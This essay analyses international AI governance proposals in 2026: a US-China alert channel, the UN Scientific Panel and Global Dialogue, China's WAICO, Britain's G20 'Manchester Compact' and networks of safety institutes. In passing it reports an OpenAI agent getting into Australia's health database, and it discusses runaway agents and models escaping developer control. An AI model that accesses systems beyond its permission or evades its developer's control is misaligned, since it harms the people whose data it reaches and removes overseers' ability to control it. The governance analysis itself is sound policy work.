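Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would also share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without an agreed threshold for alerts, each side can decide that an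 embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report.

The arrangement shows that the administration sees AI as a problem it cannot handle entirely alone, but prefers to deal with one government at a time, with no international staff and no vote for anyone else. This approach may be the right way to keep one superpower from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, because a warning has to arrive within minutes and only two governments need it.

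A direct line between the United States and China would leave out other countries. According to The News International, Australia learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had got into its health database. A US-China line would not have changed that. A direct line also does not make a wider institution unnecessary. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, six years after the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded, and they kept both the hotline and the agency.

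### Updating the agencies that exist

Nabil also opposes a general AI agency, but he wants the UN to do more than Kratsios does. Writing before the UN created its Scientific Panel, he proposes AI programmes inside existing UN agencies. Working groups of experts would first identify where the UN has an advantage. The telecommunications agency could then do more on technical standards, for example, and other agencies could help developing countries assess risks. He favours voluntary frameworks over rules that the UN tries to impose globally.

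His main reason is that AI causes very different problems. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights, and unequal access to AI for development policy. He doubts that a single agency could handle all of them well.

He also thinks comparing AI with nuclear energy is misleading. Inspectors can measure uranium, and nuclear work needs reactors and often secret knowledge. AI depends more on data, algorithms and skills that are easier to obtain, and private companies do much more of the work. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but they do not agree about the long-term risks of AI.

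Nabil cites a 2023 UN vote on autonomous weapons as evidence of how hard agreement is. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against a non-binding text, and eight more abstained, including China and Israel. The 164 countries in favour were an overwhelming majority for a recommendation, but such a majority is a poor basis for arms control if the countries that did not support the text are building the weapons.

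Much of this criticism does not apply to the September proposal. Nabil argues against a broad agency without a specific mandate, whereas Støre and Stubb asked only about the safety of frontier models. The nuclear comparison is also less misleading for frontier models than for AI in general. Nabil says that a few countries and companies have most of the expertise and capabilities, which does not fit well with low barriers to entry. The barriers are low for adapting a model that anyone can download, but very high for building a new frontier model.

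His point about vague risks has weakened since he made it, because the July incident with OpenAI's agents gave governments a concrete case to discuss. They still disagree about how likely a much worse incident is, so they would find it easier to agree on reporting incidents than on when to halt a model.

Nabil's approach looks sensible for many uses of AI, because existing agencies already have staff, budgets and members. The aviation agency knows far more about aircraft than a new AI office would, so it should probably deal with AI in cockpits. But no existing UN agency has the job of preventing a general-purpose model from escaping its developer's control. The telecommunications agency could write standards for testing such models, but it would need a new mandate and new staff to check compliance, and Washington would object much as it does to a new body. Nabil acknowledges that some problems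 may eventually need new institutions, inside or outside the UN.

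## The case for a UN-centred order that puts development first

China, Russia and many developing countries want governments to make the rules for AI at the UN, the forum where the United States least wants them made. They also think that access to the technology matters as much as its dangers. A country that will have to import nearly all of its AI has reason to want both a vote on the rules and the means to use the technology.

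Supporters of this view have different priorities. China wants the UN at the centre but has also founded its own organisation. Russia complains mainly about Western dominance. Governments like Zambia's and Costa Rica's have raised more practical questions, such as who will pay for poorer countries to take part and whether anyone tests models in their languages.

### The 118 countries

Supporters often quote a figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations report by the Secretary-General's expert advisers on AI. The advisers looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul safety summits. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none of these initiatives, while seven countries were party to all of them.

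| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven initiatives. No other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 countries that were party to none is more informative, because joining a single initiative was enough to keep a country out of that group. Even so, several of the initiatives came from closed groups or invitation-only summits, so a government may have been absent only because it was not invited.

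The advisers deliberately left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and purely regional initiatives. They therefore measured absence from certain international groups, not from all discussions of AI.

Later sources have claimed more than the figure shows. In July 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", although every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue that month. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats the 118 as every UN member except the seven that were party to all the initiatives, but that would be 186 countries. The other 68 were party to some of the initiatives.

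China and Russia are not among the 118 excluded countries, since both belong to the G20, whose AI principles were one of the seven initiatives. Their complaint is mostly about the exclusion of other countries, though a complaint made on others' behalf can still be fair.

### Who has the computing power

In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries had 10 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In the same year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models and Chinese institutions produced 35, together about 88 per cent of the total, while the rest of the world produced 13.

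These counts depend on which clusters researchers know about and which models they consider notable, but no plausible recount would put a third country close to the first two. The counts are a little awkward for China, which speaks for the countries that lack AI although it is one of the two that have most of it. China produced more than twice as many notable models as all the countries outside the top two combined.

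Costa Rica has argued that the concentration of computing infrastructure matters for safety as well as for growth. *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of a session at the first Global Dialogue, records a co-chair presenting Costa Rica's proposal and saying, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." Her point was that testing needs computing power, so the countries and companies that have it also have more influence over which risks are measured and in which languages. She said that Africa attracted only 3 per cent of global investment in data centres in 2024.

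Costa Rica wants countries to agree on some basics before the next Global Dialogue in 2027, including shared terms, comparable categories of risk, incident reports that other countries can use, and methods for testing models in many languages. It does not want every country to adopt the same regulations. Most of these proposals would also suit the September signatories.

The Scientific Panel's experts give an example of what testers elsewhere might miss. A scam in East Africa might run through mobile-money services in local languages, and safeguards that a company designed for English-speaking customers with bank cards may not work against it. To write a test for such a scam, testers need help from someone who knows how people in countries like Kenya pay their bills.

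Access to AI alone would not solve this problem. At the launch of the panel's report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026). A clinic with no specialist to refer patients to, for example, would gain little from a free chatbot.

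### What China proposes

China has been building its programme since 2023, when it published the Global AI Governance Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles: that each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI deserves respect, and that countries should develop AI as a global public good within the UN framework.

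In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang added a thirteen-point action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Mills reported that in October 2026 China released its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for more open-source cooperation so that developing countries get fair access to frontier AI and a voice in the rules.

China's offers of practical help are smaller than its language suggests. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). If China divided the places evenly among the 118 countries, each would get eight or nine a year. That could help a small ministry significantly but would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

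When China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" in September 2026, he was largely criticising US export controls. The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips and model weights, which Beijing describes as an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. A promise of equal access to AI means little to a country that cannot buy the chips. But the same chips can train a model to spot crop disease or to break into a power grid, and the seller cannot easily tell which the buyer intends.

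China's principle of sovereignty conflicts with what Norway and Finland want, even though its demand at the same meeting for public oversight of technology companies sounds similar. If each state decides how to govern AI on its own territory, a foreign inspector has no obvious right to enter a data centre in Shanghai. China can therefore support a central role for the UN and still oppose a UN body with inspectors.

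### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most concrete part of China's programme. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based, and Guterres attended the signing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026)).

Others joined quickly, and by early August SESEC counted 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number at 38, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

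Most of these countries are members only in a loose sense, because they have signed the agreement but not ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that it enters into force after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Magliveras worries that the threshold is too low, since an organisation with three members could hold a valid meeting with only two.

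The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions, as Magliveras lists them, include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, building capacity, supporting open-source software, and aligning members' rules and technical standards. None involves testing frontier models or inspecting developers. One of the organisation's stated purposes is to address AI's risks together, but so far it has no means of identifying the risks of a particular model.

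A Council of all members will make decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, that is 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. China has no veto, so under these rules the other members could outvote it.

A host country also has influence beyond its vote. Members will fund WAICO through annual contributions set according to their means, and it can also take donations from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves them. If Chinese companies and ministries supply much of the money and training, China will have a large say in what WAICO does without needing to win many votes.

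WAICO's relation to the UN is ambiguous. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. But Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, which is an odd choice for China, whose government says AI governance belongs at the UN.

China could reasonably answer that training engineers does not need the agreement of 193 states. That defence works for capacity-building but less well for technical standards. If 38 countries agree on a standard in Shanghai, the UN will be negotiating over something that a fifth of its members have already adopted.

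### The vote in the Second Committee

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (UN press release, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade"; summarised in EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and reports 42 abstentions rather than 47 (*Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026).

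The draft sounds mild for such a divisive text. Its sponsors want the Assembly to confirm that the UN is a place where governments can discuss what civilian AI could do for development. The draft also covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and includes a clause on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. None of these provisions would create a safety body or set rules for frontier models.

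Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, described its message as AI for everyone and for good. He said its supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them, Kommersant reported.

The United States opposed the substance of the draft, which its diplomats said favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU opposed the draft because of its timing and procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that Russia had departed from an earlier commitment and was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

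Norway also voted against the draft. Two months earlier, the leaders of Norway, Ireland, Canada and Australia had asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI, so they were not opposed to a role for the UN. They may have disliked the sponsor as much as the text. North Korea's co-sponsorship makes it hard to take a resolution on AI and human rights at face value.

Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Zambia had signed the WAICO agreement in July, so membership of China's organisation evidently does not guarantee that a country will vote with Russia.

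In the same committee, a draft on international trade and development passed by 134 votes to three, also with 47 abstentions. At least 55 governments that supported the trade text therefore did not support Russia's text on AI. A large majority at the UN favours putting development first, but only part of that majority supported Russia's text.

Mills calls the vote the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded and sees it as part of China's push for UN-centred rules. That link to China is doubtful, because Russia introduced the draft and Kommersant does not list China among its co-sponsors. The committee's approval is also not final. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, and Mills, writing on 2 December, mentioned only the committee's vote.

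### The proposed Global Fund

Zambia's abstention and the UN's proposed fund for AI capacity-building are both about money. The Secretary-General's advisers recommended a "Global fund for AI" in September 2024. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel's experts still described the fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General, and said it might help countries pool the data, computing power, energy and skilled people they cannot afford separately.

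By then the Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which were on the same list of recommendations. Governments seem to have found it easier to agree on experts and meetings than on a fund, since a panel of 40 part-time scientists costs very little compared with a cluster of AI chips, which needs replacing every few years.

A fund would be a fairly good test of how serious the richer governments are about access, because they could pay into it without agreeing with China about sovereignty or with Russia about hegemony. It would also weaken WAICO's appeal, because a ministry that could get training and computing time through the UN would have less reason to depend on Shanghai.

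A fund could still benefit its suppliers more than the countries it is meant to help. If it paid for subscriptions to foreign models, most of the money would go to the companies that already lead. The panel's experts warn that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Spending on local engineers, data and testing would take longer to show results but would build more lasting capacity.

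### Is this about Chinese and Russian influence?

Critics see the language of fairness as a way for Beijing to recruit supporters. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, argues that China hopes to win the Global South over to a "state-centric governance vision of technology" while Washington retreats from international rule-making. India's World adds that no strongly Western-aligned country has joined WAICO or is likely to.

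A ministry might send ten engineers to a course in Shanghai, where they would learn to use Chinese models, and they might then build the tax office's new system on those models. When WAICO's Council later considered competing technical standards, their government would prefer the one its tax system already met. This could happen without bribes or threats, and the engineers might be very happy with the course.

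American suppliers can gain influence in the same way, and Washington is competing for the same governments. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on technology and workforce development. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the start of an American response to WAICO.

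Critics are probably at least partly right about China's motives, but that does not make the complaint false. The figure of 118 came from the UN's advisers, not from Beijing, and the groups that left those countries out were mostly Western. If Western governments dismiss the gap because China talks about it, they leave China as the main country offering to close it. Asia Times similarly argues that countries used to following other people's AI rules should engage with an invitation to help write them, even one that serves Beijing's interests.

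Motives matter more in judging the remedy than in judging the complaint. A government can accept that it has had too little say and still doubt that an organisation based in Shanghai will give it more.

Many governments seem to be keeping their options open so far. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the September leaders' call. India was not among WAICO's first 37 members, although it belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members backed a core role for the UN in AI decision-making in September 2025, according to GMT8 Press.

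### Where access and safety pull apart

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for those who want both development and control. They suit poor countries well because hospitals can keep patients' records in the country, engineers can adapt the models to local languages, and no foreign company or government can later switch them off.

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The Scientific Panel's experts rate a developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model as "almost none", because users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. They rate control over closed models as much better, though still insufficient. The open-source cooperation that China promises would therefore become riskier as the models improved, and a safety body that advised against releasing a model's weights would be telling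 developing countries to go without that model.

One compromise would be to share most models openly and withhold only those that cross a dangerous capability threshold. Developing countries would have reason to be suspicious if the governments and companies that already had the best models also set the threshold. They would need their own experts to take part in the decision and interpret the test results, which is another reason they need training and computing power.

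Nuclear energy offers a precedent for combining the two aims. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries' nuclear facilities and helps them use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised help with peaceful uses.

The bargain would be harder to strike for AI, because the countries that want help have no frontier laboratories to inspect, and the two countries with the most to inspect don't need it. Developing countries can mainly offer their support for the institution. To win that support, a UN safety body would probably need a budget for training and testing from the start.

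## The case for smaller groups of states acting first

A bargain like that among 193 governments could take years. Some governments would rather start with the few that already agree on some points. This group would set common tests for frontier models, rules on what developers must disclose and a process for reporting serious incidents, then take the result to the UN once it worked. Political scientists call such a group a club because its members decide who else can join.

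### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that no country could deal with AI alone, but that Britain would "stand together with our allies to lead the way", the technology news site DIGIT reported. He hosted the first AI safety summit that November at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

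In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that before the next summit they would publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable, but not all of them met the deadline. About 60 countries signed a statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. By February 2026, when India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi, the event's name had changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Impact Summit".

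So as more governments joined the summits, they collectively said less about safety. The change of administration in Washington explains some of this, but the trend still gives reason to doubt that a club of states can grow without weakening its rules.

Smaller groups kept working on safety alongside the summits. Southeast Asian governments set up an AI safety network in 2025, when Malaysia chaired their regional association, ASEAN. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo told a session in New Delhi that the region also had to be able to enforce its standards, or they would only be "strong on paper".

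### The network of safety institutes

The most useful result of the early summits is probably a group of national institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco.

American, British and Singaporean testers tried out a joint evaluation on one of Meta's Llama models. In later rounds, a larger group tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and then tested AI agents. The exercises were meant to compare testing methods as much as to assess the models. Two institutes can give a model the same hundred hacking tasks and report different scores because one let it retry failed tasks. Neither institute has much reason to rely on the other's results until they have found such differences.

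The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so each institute has to arrange its own access, usually by agreement with the developer. Tanner and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, and that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The best practical argument for starting small is that a technical group can work with the US government's AI testers without asking the US to accept a new international authority. The US government rejects global governance of AI, but it helped found the network, and its testers have agreements with five of the leading developers. Such a group would, however, depend on the US government's willingness to share results.

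Pairs of institutes also cooperate. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information on frontier risks and good testing practice, and work together on technical standards. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### The Hiroshima reports

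The G7 started its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected reports from companies on how they follow the code. The companies all answer the same questions, such as how they look for risks and handle incidents, so outsiders can compare their answers.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in New Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports by February 2026. This is a modest number after a year, and several of the 25 do not build frontier models. The companies write the reports themselves and the OECD does not check whether they are true, so a report can reveal that a company has no plan for a runaway agent only if the company admits it.

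The governments behind the process do not seem strongly committed to it. Tanner and colleagues note that its organisers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian a month later. The leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents. Cormann named incident reporting and coordinated transparency as the most important safety infrastructure to build. Digital Watch reports that the next step would be to share more information about failures and near misses, which could grow into an international response centre.

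### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester that November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards a common set of global principles and standards, which would provide the transparency and access needed to develop AI safely (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)).

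The government gave more detail on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
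- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third come closest to common rules on disclosure and testing. The first is a goal no government would oppose, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

Burnham announced this a day after Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The institute said the practice was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and the transcript appears in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

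The plan still has no text that other governments could sign. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer that Britain would give full details of its G20 priorities only after that meeting (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The G20 is unusual because its members have little in common except size. It includes 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and both the United States and China belong. It therefore gives Britain a forum with the governments it needs, but G20 leaders decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also concludes that Britain needs the support of both.

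A deal with Washington may be possible, because six American companies have already agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. A compact that made such audits comparable between countries would require less of the Trump administration than a new institution would, though it would have to avoid the phrase "global governance".

Burnham often compares AI with the global financial crisis, when Britain "brought together the world's leading economies" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). At the 2009 London summit, G20 leaders turned a small forum founded by the G7 into the Financial Stability Board and gave every G20 country a seat. This is a good precedent for a small group that later admits more states. But by then banks had already failed and nearly every government at the summit was losing money, whereas the American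 economy is benefiting from AI.

Britain is also in an awkward position at home because it wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight now. In October, Breese wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. If Britain waits for others, it is not really going first, and its partners may ask why they should adopt rules it has not tried.

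### How a club's rule spreads

The OECD's system for testing chemicals is a useful model. Since 1981, its members have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. A company that has tested a pesticide in Germany does not need to repeat the tests for Japan. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, later joined because their exporters wanted the same advantage.

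For AI, the first stage would be a shared test. Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan want to measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network. They would have to agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. This takes time even in a small group. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared the work to deciding how far other aircraft must stay behind an Airbus A380, which took a lot of research and testing because the turbulence behind the plane varies with conditions.

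The next stage is mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the others' test results. A developer that passes in London can then skip the test in Tokyo, which gives it a reason to want more countries to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends combining mutual recognition with regular reviews, so that national rules stay compatible as the technology changes. Without reviews, members would keep accepting certificates from tests that had become too easy for newer models.

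Members could then require any developer selling in their markets to pass the test, including developers from countries outside the club, whether or not their governments agreed. The investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in New Delhi that the rest of the world combined has more people and more economic power than the countries that lead in AI. He is right about the totals, since the United States and China produce somewhat less than half of the world's output.

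But the rest of the world does not buy as a bloc. A developer could withhold its best model from a small club, and the members' own hospitals and banks would be the first to complain. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Making market access conditional on a test works best if the club is large and the test is cheap. Like Macron's similar proposal, it would not cover models that are not yet on sale.

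Non-binding rules spread much more easily. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 based its own on them the same year. Fifty countries now adhere to the OECD's version, more than belong to the OECD. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the G20 text is a sign of growing consensus but creates no direct legal obligation for any state or organisation. This shows that a group of states can spread its vocabulary, which is useful, but a government can adopt a principle about transparency without making any company disclose anything.

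### Fifty older safeguards

Supporters of starting small can also appeal to history. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) collects fifty older ways of stopping or checking a decision, such as the football referee, quarantine for ships, and outsiders' annual test of the Royal Mint's coins. According to the paper, almost every one began as a single rule adopted by "one party without waiting for the rest".

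Their method supports this only weakly. They tagged each entry by the questions about AI it illustrates: who inside an organisation can say no, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. No tag records who started the mechanism or whether others joined later. They ranked the entries by how familiar they thought each was to a general reader, and familiar safeguards are mostly ones that lasted. A rule that one city adopted and every other city ignored would probably not make the list, so the list cannot show how often going first works.

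Some of the examples don't fit the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. The Nuremberg tribunal, which rejected obedience to orders as a defence, worked under a charter that four Allied governments had negotiated. Rosenbacke and colleagues do call the examples "purely illustrative" and warn that they are not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

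Banking is a better case than the total of fifty. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Laws later took over this role. Supervisors from 28 jurisdictions now write common standards in the Basel Committee.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote mainly for AI laboratories, but their distinction between two kinds of commitment matters just as much for states. Without waiting for its competitors, a laboratory can publish who can stop a release and how long its safety checks took, but it cannot safely promise to halt a training run while they continue theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that binding commitments to stop should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, like a treaty that needs a minimum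 number of ratifications.

A few governments can start on disclosure, incident reports and shared tests, because each of them learns something even if nobody else joins. An agreement to slow down AI development would need the main competitors from the start. The case for smaller groups acting first is therefore convincing for rules about sharing information, but it doesn't offer much support for starting a slowdown that way.

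### Who gets in, and what they promise

Critics object that smaller groups leave out most of the world. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the established Western-led AI bodies admit members who share certain values. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists limited participation in joint assessments of frontier risks as a problem, with standards and procedures "confined to a few countries". The 118 countries that were party to none of seven prominent initiatives would have good reason to distrust another.

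A club can admit more countries as it grows, as the Financial Stability Board and the chemicals system did. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which could help them qualify. But a country that joins late has to accept rules that others wrote, and changing an established test is harder than helping to design it. Kenya joined the institutes' network at the start, and the network tested models in Kiswahili within a year. That testing might have taken much longer if Kenya had still been waiting to join.

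Membership is not always secure either. South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, but in November of that year Trump said he would not invite it to the Miami summit.

The other charge is that clubs mostly produce promises. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty had no binding provision on general-purpose AI. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the group's 85 binding provisions. The agencies with enforcement powers were generally not the ones in charge of AI. Even if these governments agreed on a common test tomorrow, many would have no law requiring developers to take it.

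Supporters reply that voluntary rules often come before binding ones, as in banking. That is reasonable, but three years after the Bletchley summit, the EU's rules are the main example of frontier safety rules with legal force across several countries, and the EU made them through its own legislature, not through the summits.

Agreements made by universal bodies can also be unenforceable. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, but it does not bind them. They had decided to write it two years earlier, which is quick enough to cast some doubt on the idea that only a small group can move fast.

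### Governments that want both

Five of the network's ten founding members are also listed as first-day signatories of the September 2026 leaders' call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the European Commission. They evidently see a club and a UN institution as compatible. In both settings, governments are asking for comparable tests, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. They disagree mainly about whether the club or the UN institution should come first, and about who should have a say before the first standards are finished.

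The two plans could complement each other. A new institution would need tests that work, and the institutes are already developing some. The institutes need more governments to trust their results, and a universal body could help build that trust.

Governments could also use either plan as an excuse to avoid the other, by saying that the G20 is already dealing with the problem or that they are waiting for the UN. Norway and Britain might reduce that risk by submitting the same draft standards to both. Kenya would gain from this, because it could use the network's methods now and argue about them later in a body where every African country had a vote.

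## What the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue have achieved

The UN already has two AI bodies that serve all its members, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Supporters of adding a third, for safety, cite them as proof that the UN can act, while sceptics say they have only added more reports and meetings. The two sides often have different achievements in mind, whether creating institutions, giving governments shared knowledge, or changing how states and companies behave. The UN has created the institutions and made a good start on the shared knowledge, but there is very little evidence so far that anyone outside the UN behaves differently.

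### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an AI agency

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In September 2024 they published the report in which they counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives and made seven recommendations.

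| Recommendation | Purpose | Did the August 2025 resolution create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do and what the risks are | Yes |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year | Yes, but once a year |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems | No |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, computing power and data | No |
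| Global fund | Help pay for what poorer countries cannot afford | No |
| Data framework | Agree on principles for the data that developers train AI on | No |
| AI office | Support all of the above from inside the UN Secretariat | No |

In January 2025, the UN came close to the last of these in another way, by turning its technology envoy's office into a permanent Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

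The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. They pointed to the difficulty of building large international institutions and preferred a network with a small office at its centre. The United Nations report also says that if the risks became more acute, AI might need institutions with more authority for tasks such as monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response.

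In 2024 the advisers' answer was "not yet". The leaders who signed the September 2026 call are in effect arguing that the time has come. But the advisers did not say how acute the risks would have to be to change their answer, and nobody at the UN has the job of deciding. The Scientific Panel would be the natural choice, except that governments told it not to make recommendations.

### From the Compact to the August 2025 resolution

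UN members committed to a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted in September 2024. The advisers had published their final report only days earlier, although an interim version had been available since December 2023.

Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work. The founding paragraph of a June 2025 draft described a multidisciplinary panel of 40 people who would write "scientific assessments" (UN General Assembly, 2025). By 24 June, negotiators had strengthened the wording in a new draft, so that the panel would have "balanced geographic representation" and its assessments would be "evidence-based" (UN General Assembly, 2025).

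The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records speeches from that day that showed what each side had wanted. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, stressed sovereignty, capacity-building and full inclusion in AI governance.

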